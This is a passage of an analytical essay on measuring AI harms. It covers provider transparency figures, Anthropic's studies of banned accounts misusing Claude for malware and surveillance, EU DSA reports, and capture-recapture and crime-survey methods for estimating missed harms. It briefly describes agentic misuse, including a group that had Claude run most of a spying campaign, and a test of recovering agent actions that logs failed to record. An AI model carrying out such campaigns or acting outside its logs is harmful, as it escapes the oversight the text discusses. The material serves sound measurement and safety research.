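OpenAI reported that its updated model met the company's standard in 91% of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. These conversations are a poor guide to ordinary use. The standard is also open to dispute, because the clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

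Journalists turned the percentages into numbers of people. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied 0.07% by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 560,000, and described them as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. That description is wrong, because OpenAI had looked for possible signs of psychosis or mania in what people wrote, whatever they had come to ask. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people for each of the other two rows. Adding the three numbers would count some people twice, because the categories overlap.

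The Windows Central writer knew of no earlier disclosure of this kind by an AI company that large, and no competitor seems to have published the same weekly figures since. Anthropic's transparency page links to a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm but gives no figure for how often they occur. A rival chatbot could have twice ChatGPT's rate of such conversations, or handle them much worse, without anyone outside the company knowing.

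If a competitor did publish a rate, it would be comparable with OpenAI's only if both companies counted the same things as harm. OpenAI says that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones. A rate from another company, with different definitions and a different detection system, would be even harder to compare.

### Case studies of misuse

Companies also describe particular cases of misuse. The largest such study is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account had done and matched its actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much Claude had contributed and how much damage resulted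 or could have resulted.

The results show what people can do with Claude, since one well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware, and 54 used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had set Claude up to carry out most of its spying campaign by itself.

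The results don't show how common any of this is. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, and the 832 they studied are fewer than one in 1,700 of the accounts Anthropic banned in that period. Claude Code featured in 80% of the cases, but this doesn't mean that 80% of hackers who misuse Claude do so through Claude Code. A long coding session probably leaves more evidence than a few questions in a chat window, which would make those accounts more likely to qualify for the study.

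The same caution applies to the study's rise in risk scores. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher went from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that hackers are using AI in more dangerous ways, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If riskier accounts had become about 2.5 times as likely as the others to enter the sample, the whole rise would have appeared with no change in what hackers were doing.

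Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation, which is that investigators merely recorded more detail in the second half of the study. If they had, they should have found more techniques per account, but the median was 16 in both halves. The techniques also shifted towards work inside a victim's network, though a change in which accounts investigators caught could also have produced that shift.

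Anthropic has used the study's findings to tune its classifiers towards the techniques that go with high risk scores, so the next group of banned accounts should look more dangerous than the last even if the people misusing Claude are the same.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that the company has found. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes one from Mali, in which a single subscriber used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believed the subscriber was a consultant working with the country's intelligence service. It banned the account, which adds only one to a total of banned accounts, but the system kept running because it used other AI models on local computers.

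The choice of topics also reflects the company's interests. One of the seven kinds of harm in the September report is distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers. Distillation can hurt Anthropic's business, and the company sees wider dangers in it, but it is very different from fraud or surveillance. A provider whose models nobody copies would have no such cases to report.

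OpenAI publishes similar case reports, many of them about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts. Reports on these campaigns are especially hard to generalise from, because a campaign succeeds partly by avoiding notice. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that most of the influence operations it caught had drawn little or no real engagement before it stopped them. The ones it missed may have been more skilful, and may have reached more people because nobody stopped them.

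### The European Union's common template

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. Early reports differed so much in format that researchers struggled to compare them, so the EU introduced a common template, which took effect in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used it.

The template gives the two companies the same headings. *Notices* are complaints from users and outside organisations, *orders* come from governments, and *own-initiative* measures are those a company takes without either. But OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describe very different things under these headings.

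| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–December 2025 | May–December 2025 |
| Services | ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developers' forum and the video generator Sora 1 | Only those features of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA |
| How it counts | Several actions against one piece of content count separately, and warnings count as suspensions | Includes web addresses that its search supplier blocks on its instructions |

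If OpenAI sends a warning, then removes a video and closes the account that made it, that counts as three actions. Anthropic noted that the template is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai, and OpenAI warned that its figures may not be comparable with those of other services or other years.

Even the distinction between illegal content and content that breaks a company's own rules depends on how the company reviews content. In its report for 2024, OpenAI explained that it considers the law only if content passes its own rules and someone has alleged that the content is illegal. It therefore counted everything it moderated on its own initiative that year as a breach of its terms. A company that checked the law first could moderate identical content and report much of it as illegal.

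A change to a product can also dominate the figures. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 80% of OpenAI's own-initiative actions in 2024 came from one automatic operation. OpenAI had dropped a feature that let users make links to their chats discoverable, and removing the existing links counted as moderation. Anyone who compared 2024 with 2025 without knowing this could have concluded that harmful content had fallen sharply.

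The number of notices depends on whether users think it is worth complaining. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's online form to report harmful replies from ChatGPT. OpenAI left nearly all of the reports unanswered. The test was small, and OpenAI may have logged the reports without replying. But users who hear nothing back will probably stop complaining, and the number of notices will then fall even if ChatGPT's replies are no better.

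Social media companies have much more experience with these reports, but their figures also have serious problems. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports that eight large platforms filed under the new template and compared them with 630 million records the platforms had sent to a separate EU database. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database records. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.

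Regulators could fix these faults with clearer instructions and stricter checks, but differences in detection would remain, as they did among the four medical centres that shared a written definition of infection. Even if Providers A and B both filled in the template perfectly, A would enter 900 own-initiative measures and B 150.

Dividing OpenAI's moderation figures by its user numbers would give a meaningless rate because the two cover different services. OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for the six months to September 2025, but that number covers only ChatGPT's search function (Euronews, 2025), while the moderation figures also cover four other services. The EU has since placed ChatGPT under stricter rules for very large services. Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* notes that these include a duty to assess risks to users' physical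 and mental well-being, which could produce more useful evidence than counts of deleted content.

### An index that treats bans as incidents

Trout and colleagues combined several of these disclosures to investigate whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use. They wrote for insurers, who would like a measure for AI equivalent to road deaths per mile driven.

Trout and colleagues' incident index averages four series: AI Incident Database entries about generative or advanced AI, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. OpenAI's series combines its DSA figures with its hotline reports, and Anthropic's combines its bans with its hotline reports. A second index measures usage by the number of users and messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8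 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

They warn that the company series are subject to *detection investment bias*, their name for surveillance bias in this setting, and that the criteria for detecting and reporting violations can change over time. The series also mix harms that happened with harms a company prevented, for example by banning someone before an attack.

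Trout and colleagues argue that including prevented harms makes their conclusion safer, because the ratio fell even though these harms inflate the number of incidents. This is true only if prevented harms grew as a share of the total, because the index measures growth since the starting year. If they made up half of each year's total, they would not affect the index at all. Their share may well have grown as companies invested in detection, but nobody has published the figures that would confirm it.

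The news reports may be biased in the opposite direction. Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists cover a shrinking share of AI incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make incidents per unit of use fall even if AI were no safer. Excluding the AI Incident Database weakens the result, but the ratio still falls by 69%. Excluding lawsuits as well leaves only the company disclosures, and the ratio then rises sharply. They attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, which is reasonable, since neither Anthropic's bans nor OpenAI's DSA figures go back that far.

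The company figures can be compared with usage more directly for OpenAI alone. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the number of cases per message fell by about an eighth. What that means for safety depends on OpenAI's sensitivity, which isn't public. If it rose from 40% to 60%, harm per message fell by about 42%. If it dropped from 60% to 40%, harm per message rose by about 31%. (The comparison is rough in any case, because the messages come from all over the world and the DSA figures only from the EU.)

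The index ends in 2025, before Anthropic's jump to 11.4 million bans. At that pace, the company would ban nearly 23 million accounts in 2026, up from 2.1 million in 2025. An updated index would record this as a more than tenfold rise in one of its measures of incidents, even if every additional ban came from stricter enforcement.

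## Estimating missed harms from overlapping lists

A company's own figures leave out the harms it missed. If someone else has a separate list of harms from the same company, the overlap between the two lists can give an estimate of how many cases are on neither. Statisticians call this method *capture-recapture*, because biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then seeing how many of the next catch are marked.

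### The two-list estimate

*Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) explains the idea with the example of estimating how many fish are in a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back, then later catches another 100. If 20 of the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 500.

The same reasoning works for harms that a company's staff find and harms that its users report. If users are just as likely to report a harm whether or not staff found it, then

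cases on both lists ÷ user-reported cases = staff-found cases ÷ all cases

and rearranging gives

all cases = staff-found cases × user-reported cases ÷ cases on both lists

Here is the calculation for Providers A and B, each with 200 user reports.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that staff found | 900 | 150 |
| Harms that users reported | 200 | 200 |
| Harms on both lists | 180 | 15 |
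| Distinct known harms | 920 | 335 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A has nearly three times as many known harms as B, but its estimated total is half of B's, so the estimate corrects their ranking. It also gives each company's sensitivity, since A's staff found 180 of the 200 harms its users reported (90%) and B's staff found 15 of 200 (7.5%).

When the overlap is small, the plain formula tends to give too high a total, and when there is no overlap it gives no answer at all. The statistician Douglas Chapman published a version in 1951 that works better for small numbers:

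all cases = (staff-found + 1) × (user-reported + 1) ÷ (both + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula still gives 1,000 for A but lowers B's total to 1,896. The usual 95% interval is about 960 to 1,040 for A and about 1,080 to 2,710 for B. B's estimate is much less certain because it depends on only 15 shared cases, but its entire range is above A's.

### What the estimate assumes

Those intervals allow only for chance. They are also only as good as four assumptions about the lists.

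The population must be *closed*, which means both lists draw on the same set of harms. Suppose A's staff list covers 2026, but half of the 200 user reports are about harms from 2025. The overlap then falls to about 90 and A's estimate doubles to 2,000, the same as B's.

Analysts must also match cases correctly. If they fail to recognise five of B's 15 shared cases as the same, B's estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. This mistake is easy to make when staff file cases by account and users complain about single conversations. Treating two different cases as one lowers the estimate.

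Every harm should have an *equal chance of capture*, and the method can't estimate harms that have no chance of getting onto either list. Imagine that neither staff nor users can notice 1,500 of B's 2,000 harms, such as scams written in code whose victims never realise what happened. Both lists can then include only the other 500. If staff find 150 of these and users report 200, with an average overlap of 60, the formula gives a total of 500 and misses the remaining 1,500.

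Less extreme differences matter too. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) shows that the estimate from two lists is too low if the cases that are unlikely to appear on one list are equally unlikely to appear on the other. In one of its examples, the lists together contain 20% of all cases and the estimate is 44% too low. The error is smaller if a case's chance of appearing on one list is unrelated to its chance of appearing on the other, so that users often notice what staff miss.

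Finally, the lists must be *independent*, so that getting onto one doesn't change a case's chance of getting onto the other.

### When one list feeds the other

Companies break the independence assumption whenever they act on user reports, as they should. Suppose B's staff find 100 harms through their own searches and another 50 by following up what users told them. Users happen to have reported 10 of the first 100 as well, so 60 of the 150 harms that staff found are also on the user list. The estimate is now

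150 × 200 ÷ 60 = 500

B appears to have half as many harms as A when it really has twice as many. B would also have these three numbers if 1,500 of its harms were impossible to notice, so an outsider couldn't tell which problem caused the low estimate.

Dependence can also make an estimate too high. If a company removes a harmful image before anyone sees it, no user will report it, and the overlap shrinks. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both overestimates and underestimates. It suggests that French hospital data lead to underestimates, because the doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying the other registers.

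Referrals distort the estimate most for a company that searches badly. If A's staff followed up every user report, their list would grow from 900 to 920 and the overlap from 180 to 200. A's estimate would then fall from 1,000 to 920. If every harm on B's staff list came from a user report, B's estimate would fall from 2,000 to 200.

In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call referred cases "precaptured". They compare a referral to netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting them again as part of the next catch. They advise choosing sources that don't refer cases to each other or, failing that, recording where each case came from and when it reached each list. If B had kept such records, an analyst could drop the 50 referred cases from the staff list. That would leave 100 staff-found harms with an overlap of 10, and the estimate would return to 2,000.

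### Three or more lists

With a third list, analysts can estimate some of the dependence between lists instead of assuming there is none. Suppose the police also keep a list of harms involving B. Each harm then falls into one of eight groups, depending on which of the three lists include it. Analysts can count the harms in seven of these groups and want to estimate the number in the eighth, which are on none of the lists.

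They usually do this with a *log-linear model*, which builds up the logarithm of each expected count from several terms:

log(expected count) = baseline + a term for each list the case is on + a term for each pair of those lists + a term for being on all three

A positive pair term means that cases on one list are more likely to be on the other, as happens with referrals. The model has eight unknown terms (one baseline, three lists, three pairs and one three-way term) but only seven counts, so the analyst has to fix one term, usually by setting the three-way term to zero.

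This amounts to assuming that the link between any two lists is equally strong among cases on the third list and cases off it. Statisticians measure the link with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (cases on both × cases on neither) ÷ (cases only on one × cases only on the other)

For harms on the police list, the analyst knows how many appear in staff finds only, user reports only, both, or neither, and can calculate the odds ratio between staff finds and user reports. For harms not on the police list, the analyst doesn't know how many appear in neither, and this is the number to be estimated. The model solves for it by assuming that the odds ratio is the same for both groups of harms. No data can test that assumption, because the test would require the missing number.

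Adding more lists doesn't remove the problem, because there is still one more unknown term than there are counts. Four lists give 15 counts and 16 unknown terms, and five give 31 and 32. Binette and Steorts show that, in large samples, if the highest-order term is assumed to be zero but is really γ, the estimated number of missed cases is e^γ times the true number. The estimate is about twice the true number when γ is 0.7 and about half when γ is −0.7.

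Jones and colleagues show how much this choice can matter, using records of people in England who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–2010. Three lists, from drug treatment, probation and arrests for possession, together contained 192,551 people. The researchers fitted four models, each leaving out a different term.

| Link that the model leaves out | Estimated number of users |
|---|---|
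| Treatment and probation | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest | 404,000 |
| The three-way term | 927,000 |

All four models reproduce the seven counts perfectly, so tests of fit cannot distinguish between them. The usual rule gives an estimate of 927,000, which is more than three times the previously published estimate and which experts consider infeasible. When Jones and colleagues added a list from prisons, the best-fitting model gave 1.6 million.

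Jones and colleagues also simulated lists for a population of 200,000 with referrals between sources. In one simulation, the usual model gave an estimate of 306,500, and the 95% intervals of all four models excluded the true total. A model with the correct pattern of referrals gave an estimate of 199,800. They could build that model only because they had created the referrals. An analyst working with real lists would have to learn about referrals from the organisations that keep the lists.

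### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The best-known recent argument about the method concerns victims of modern slavery, which includes human trafficking and forced labour. In 2013, the UK's National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office (the interior ministry), sorted them into five lists according to who had come across them: local authorities, charities, the police, other government bodies or the public. He added pair terms to the model one at a time, as long as each one improved the fit, and estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000 victims. The government used this estimate in the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

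Silverman called the result tentative. The report also suggested that some links between lists might come from referrals, for example from local authorities to charities or the police. Only 221 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list, so the estimate of thousands of unseen victims depended on a small overlap.

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) raised two main objections in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. One was that Silverman's procedure used the same data to choose a model and to calculate the interval, without allowing for the uncertainty in that choice. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets resembling the British one, with a true average of 8,432 unseen victims. The procedure's 95% intervals contained that number only 39.1% of the time. Keeping all ten pair terms raised this to 94.4%, but with the real data it gave a range of about 6,200 to 20,800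 for the total.

They also objected that Silverman had left out every three-way term without justification. They tried another standard way of choosing terms, which starts with a complicated model and removes unnecessary terms. This method kept two three-way terms and estimated 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap with Silverman's. When they included every pair and three-way term, and replaced some zero counts with small numbers to make the calculation work, the interval ran from 2,751 to 64,373.

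Supporters of the method have answered the objection about intervals better than the one about three-way terms. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, conceded that a small proportion of possible models gave rather different answers and proposed a more stable Bayesian approach. But stable estimates can still be wrong, and Whitehead and colleagues point out that this approach also assumes there are no three-way terms.

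Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method in a letter, *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). The critics answered in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020). By the critics' account, Vincent and colleagues argued that the simulations should have left out the four pair terms that the original analysis had found unnecessary. The critics replied that a sound method should work whatever the truth is. They also acknowledged progress on the intervals. Statisticians had begun to allow for the choice of model by repeating the whole analysis on resampled data, which widened the British interval to 9,300–14,300. In one set of simulations, intervals of this kind contained the true number 90% of the time.

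Binette and Steorts tested the estimates against known totals. In one test, local authorities had listed 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists. Binette and Steorts set the local authorities' list aside and used the overlaps among the other lists to estimate the 94. They ran 11 such tests with data from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, and left one out of the summary because its lists didn't overlap at all. In the other 10, 90% of the intervals from the method most like Silverman's contained the true total, and its estimates were typically about 14% too low. Binette and Steorts called the results "highly encouraging".

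However, everyone in these tests was on at least one list. People whom every organisation misses may be much harder to find. Binette and Steorts calculate that realistic differences in how hard people are to find could halve an estimate, even with six lists. They also found that a tiny change in the rule for including pair terms widened the British interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000.

The critics are right that the published range was far too narrow. The estimate is still reasonable evidence that the authorities had missed many victims, since even the rival model's estimate of 5,552 implies that they had missed about half. Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking the number of known victims instead, but that number, like any raw count, also rises when detection improves. They reply that analysts might know about changes in detection and allow for them. To do that accurately, analysts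 would need to know what share of victims the authorities had found each year, which is what capture-recapture is meant to estimate.

Official advice has conflicted. The Office for National Statistics said in *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) that no suitable method existed for counting victims accurately, and recommended against repeating the 2014 approach. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) recommended capture-recapture as the "least-biased" method for slavery as a whole. That review came from the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, to which Silverman also belonged when publishing the 2019 paper, so it isn't entirely independent. It also found that the Home Office merges repeat referrals of the same person into one record, which erases the overlap that the method needs. An AI company that merges duplicate reports without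 keeping their sources would lose the same information.

### A test with a known total

Nobody can directly check the estimates of how many slavery victims the UK had in 2013, because the true number is unknown. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture where the true total was available, using the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. These were ordinary actions rather than harms, so the results are evidence about the estimator but not about how safe agents are.

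Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system that kept three incomplete records of the agents' actions. These were a log from the sending side, a log from the receiving side, and the system's final state, which showed an action's effects unless a later action had undone them. In the main experiment, Theodoro shut down the relays that carried the two logs for 15 to 45 seconds, so that entries really went missing. A separate program counted every action, but the estimator had no access to that count.

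The estimator treated the two logs as one list and the final state as the other, then applied the two-list formula with a widened interval. Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults such as late calls, many of which occurred while the test laptop was low on battery. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the remaining 277 runs (97%). Counting the excluded runs as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300 (90%). That is probably too harsh, because the interval contained the true number in 19 of the 20 excluded runs that left complete records.

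This was easier than estimating B's harms, because the three records together missed only 7% of actions on average, whereas B's two lists miss 83% of its harms. The test also used a single system, and the runs reused many of the same sessions, so the 277 successes and failures provide less information than 277 separate tests would.

The final-state record was essential. When Theodoro used only the two logs, which had lost entries during the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The logs agreed closely because both had missed the same actions, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low.

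Theodoro also deleted entries from complete logs to see how the estimator would fail. In one simulation, entries were a fifth more likely to go missing if they concerned actions that couldn't be seen in the final state. The estimator's interval contained the true number 18.7% of the time (25.4% with a different set of random draws). The interval was hardly wider than before, so the error couldn't be detected from the result. Matching entries by what an action did, instead of by an exact identifier, also reduced how often the interval contained the true number, to 40.1% in one of two test environments.

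Theodoro concludes that an analyst has to check how the logs work, because the estimate alone doesn't show when it has failed. For an AI company, this means finding out how each harm got onto each list and which harms all the lists are likely to miss.

### Which lists exist for AI providers

The most obvious pair of lists is cases found by staff and cases reported by users, and a company already has both. But the method requires the number of cases on both lists, which published totals don't give. The EU's template separates outside notices from a company's own measures without showing how many cases involved both. Anthropic's breakdown of its hotline reports by detection method adds up to slightly less than the total, so Anthropic apparently assigns each report to one method and doesn't show how many were found by two.

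A company could reduce the effect of referrals without making users wait for help. It could respond to user reports as usual, then run its detection tools on all the conversations from the same period, without including data on which ones users had reported. Staff who checked the results would also have to work without that information. A classifier trained on past complaints would still be better at finding the kinds of harm that users notice, so some dependence between the lists would remain.

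This pair of lists suits harms that users want to report, such as a chatbot's dangerous advice. When the user is the offender, as in fraud or the production of abuse images, the other list has to come from victims, the police or the public.

NCMEC receives both company reports and tips from the public, so it could look for accounts that appear in both. NCMEC compared the numbers of reports and tips for Roblox, but the overlap would also give an estimate of the total number of offending accounts. The overlap would be too large if parents told the company as well as the hotline, and too small if a child knew only the offender's username on a different app.

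Lists of abuse images from different companies are particularly poor for this kind of estimate because many companies search with the same NCMEC hash list. Their results would overlap heavily, so the estimate would be too low.

News-based incident databases have a similar problem. Suppose B's 2,000 harms lead to 40 news stories, and two databases each pick up half of the stories at random. Each has 20 cases, 10 of them shared, and the formula gives

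20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40

This estimate gives the exact number of news stories, but the 1,960 harms that never reached the news have no effect on it. As with Theodoro's two logs, the same cases are missing from each database for the same reason.

The estimate can also be too high, because the databases define incidents differently and the OECD monitor may list one event several times. Both problems make the overlap too small compared with the lists. An analyst who found few shared incidents couldn't tell whether the databases had missed many harms or were counting different things.

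Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, face similar difficulties in counting deaths at sea. They started from a database of 1,562 incidents in which 25,712 people died or went missing between 2014 and 2025, and sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model allows for dependence between the lists, since journalists often rely on official statements, and for large disasters being more likely to be reported. It estimates between 31,922 and 41,413 deaths.

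An AI researcher could sort each incident's sources in the same way, into courts, companies, victims' groups and the press. But Zens and Sigman warn that one team collected all the sources in their database. If that team learned of an incident from a UN agency, it might not have recorded a newspaper report of the same event. The editors of an AI incident database may also stop looking once they have one good article, which would make the sources appear to overlap less than they do.

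The more reliable way to get an independent list is to create one. For the 2011 UK census, statisticians carried out a separate survey and used its overlap with the census to estimate how many people the census had missed. If a researcher picks AI users or conversations at random, the company's earlier findings can't affect the selection.

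## Surveys that ask people whether they were harmed

Criminologists have long used *victimization surveys*, which ask a random sample of people what happened to them, whether or not anyone reported it. The FBI has collected police counts since 1930, but most US crimes never reach the police (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025, *When Crime Statistics Diverge*). The US government therefore began surveying households in 1973, partly to measure these missing crimes, known as the "dark figure". England and Wales followed in 1982.

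### How the two national crime surveys work

The US National Crime Victimization Survey picks areas at random, then picks addresses within them. Interviewers try to speak to everyone aged 12 or over at each address. They first ask each person whether various things have happened to them. Anyone who mentions an incident then answers detailed questions about it, including whether the police found out.

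The questions cover only the previous six months, because people forget older events or misremember when they happened. Households stay in the sample for three and a half years and are interviewed every six months, seven times in all. The repeat interviews help correct the common mistake of remembering an old event as a recent one. If someone describes in July a burglary they already described in January, the interviewer can leave it out.

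The Crime Survey for England and Wales works in a similar way. According to the Office for National Statistics' *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), interviewers visit addresses drawn from a postal list and pick one adult at random from each household. If that person refuses, the interviewer can't interview someone else. The screening questions cover 31 types of offence, according to the same office's *Overview of the Crime Survey for England and Wales screener module redesign*.

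| | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Everyone aged 12 or over in the household | One person aged 16 or over |
| Period covered by the questions | 6 months | 12 months |
| Latest number of people interviewed | 152,150 (2025) | 31,350 (year to March 2026) |
| Share of those selected who took part | About 41% | 48% |

Neither survey covers murder, since the victim can't answer, or crimes against businesses. Both also leave out people in prisons and care homes.

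The US survey produces two rates from the same answers. In 2024 there were 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, but 14.5 people per 1,000 were victims, because some were attacked more than once. Researchers surveying chatbot users would also have to choose between counting harms and counting people harmed. If a chatbot gives one person dangerous advice ten times, they could count ten harms or one harmed user.

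### How much crime the police hear about

According to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), victims or witnesses reported about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations to the police in 2024. These are the latest figures, as the preliminary results for 2025 don't include a reporting share. Some victims didn't report the crime because they feared revenge or thought the police could do nothing, and others because they considered it too trivial or too personal.

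The share of crimes that victims report to police varies so much by type of crime that police counts distort their relative frequency. Victims reported 75% of vehicle thefts but only 25% of other household thefts. The survey estimated nearly 13 other household thefts for every vehicle theft, but only about four for every vehicle theft among those that victims reported.

The shares for individual crimes can be very noisy. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of sexual assaults that victims reported fell from 46% to 24%, while the share of robberies rose from 42% to 73%. Both changes were statistically significant, but victims' behaviour is unlikely to have changed so much in one year. Only half of the usual sample received the standard questionnaire in 2024. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely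 reason for a similar jump in the share for serious violence as a whole.

A reporting share is valuable because it supplies what a raw count lacks. In the earlier example, Providers A and B each received 200 reports from users. Suppose a survey found that 20% of A's victims had reported the harm to the company, but only 10% of B's. Dividing the reports by the shares gives

A: 200 ÷ 0.20 = 1,000 harms

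B: 200 ÷ 0.10 = 2,000 harms

which are the correct totals. The survey would have to find a lot of victims, though. If it found 100 of B's and 10 of them had reported, the 95% interval for B's total would run from about 1,100 to 3,600.

### Whether more police means more recorded crime

Surveys also let economists study why places with more police record more crime, a question Wheeler could not resolve. If victims are more willing to report crimes when more officers are around, recorded crime could rise after a city hires police even as real crime falls.

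Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, estimated the size of this effect in three ways. The first estimate used surveys of about 10,000 households in each of 26 US cities in the early 1970s. In cities with more officers per resident, victims usually reported a slightly larger share of crimes. The largest effect was for household theft, where having 10% more officers was associated with a rise in the share reported from 26.0% to 26.4%. Only the result for robbery was statistically significant. The second estimate used the national survey from 1973 to 1991 and found somewhat larger effects, but none was statistically significant.

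For the third approach, Levitt used police records from 59 large cities and compared other crimes with murder. Police learn of almost every murder, so murders serve as the baseline, as deaths did in the Korean thyroid studies. If extra officers prevent all crimes equally well but also lead to more reporting, recorded robberies and assaults should rise relative to murders. Most recorded crimes did. With 10% more officers, recorded rapes rose by about 4% relative to murders. Recorded vehicle thefts didn't rise, which makes sense because insurers already require owners to report them.

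The weakness of this approach is that it assumes police prevent all crimes equally well. If extra officers were better at preventing murder than theft, the ratio would rise without any change in reporting. Across all three methods, each additional officer was associated with about five more reports of serious crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. Levitt considered this reporting bias relatively small.

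Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, reached a different conclusion with data from 21 areas of England and Wales between 2001 and 2008. They estimated the effect of police numbers twice, once on crimes the police recorded and once on crimes people described in the survey. The two estimates were similar for property crime but differed for violent crime. Vollaard and Hamed concluded that more police reduce crime and also increase the share of it, especially violent crime, that they record. They found the resulting bias to be large.

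The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look because Levitt's first two methods measured only whether victims contacted the police, while Vollaard and Hamed's comparison also covers whether the police then recorded the crime. Officers probably have more discretion over recording a fight outside a pub than a burglary. Similarly, an AI company that hires more people to read complaints might receive no more of them than before but record a larger share.

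The effect may also have affected national trends. Lauritsen and Lopez cite an analysis that attributes part of the rise in recorded US violence between 1973 and 1992 to more productive policing.

### When police records and surveys disagree

Between 2021 and 2022, violent crime fell by 2% in the FBI's figures, while the survey's rate of violence other than simple assault rose by 75%. With simple assault included, the survey's rate rose by 42%.

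Lauritsen and Lopez attribute most such gaps to differences in method. The US survey assigns crimes to the year of the interview, so a robbery in November 2021 could count towards 2022. This usually makes little difference, but it mattered for 2021 because violence rose quickly in the second half of that year. The survey's rate of serious violence for 2021 was 4.7 per 1,000 people by date of interview and 6.1 by date of crime. So part of the rise the survey showed for 2022 had already happened in 2021.

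The FBI's figures also had problems. In 2021 it stopped accepting data in an older format, and the share of the population covered by the police forces that sent in data fell from about 95% to 65%, so the FBI had to estimate the rest. Over several decades the two sources show similar trends in serious violence, burglary and vehicle theft, so their disagreement is more a reason not to rely on one year's change than a reason to distrust either source.

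Recent robbery figures from England and Wales also moved in opposite directions. In *Lawless Britain* (2026), the journalist Fraser Nelson points out that robberies in the survey fell from 65,000 to 54,000 in a year, a record low, while police records of business robbery rose by 67%. Most of the rise came from a rule change in April 2025 that had police record violent thefts from shops as robberies. The National's *Robbery, harassment and fraud rise across England and Wales* (2026) also links the increase to new recording instructions. The survey doesn't cover businesses, so both figures could be right even without the rule change.

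The fall in robberies to a "record low" of 54,000 could easily be chance. England and Wales have about 50 million people aged 16 or over, so 54,000 robberies is about one per 1,000 people. In a survey of about 31,000, that is very roughly 33 robberies, compared with 40 the year before. The evidence for the long decline in violence is much stronger. Incidents fell from 4.46 million in 1995 to 939,000 in the year to June 2026.

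Police data is sometimes a better source than a survey. The FBI estimated that vehicle thefts fell by nearly 19% in 2024, while the survey showed no significant change. The FBI's estimate is more likely to be right, because victims report three quarters of vehicle thefts to the police and the police count has no sampling error. Surveys are most useful for harms that few victims report.

### How the questions and the refusals affect the answer

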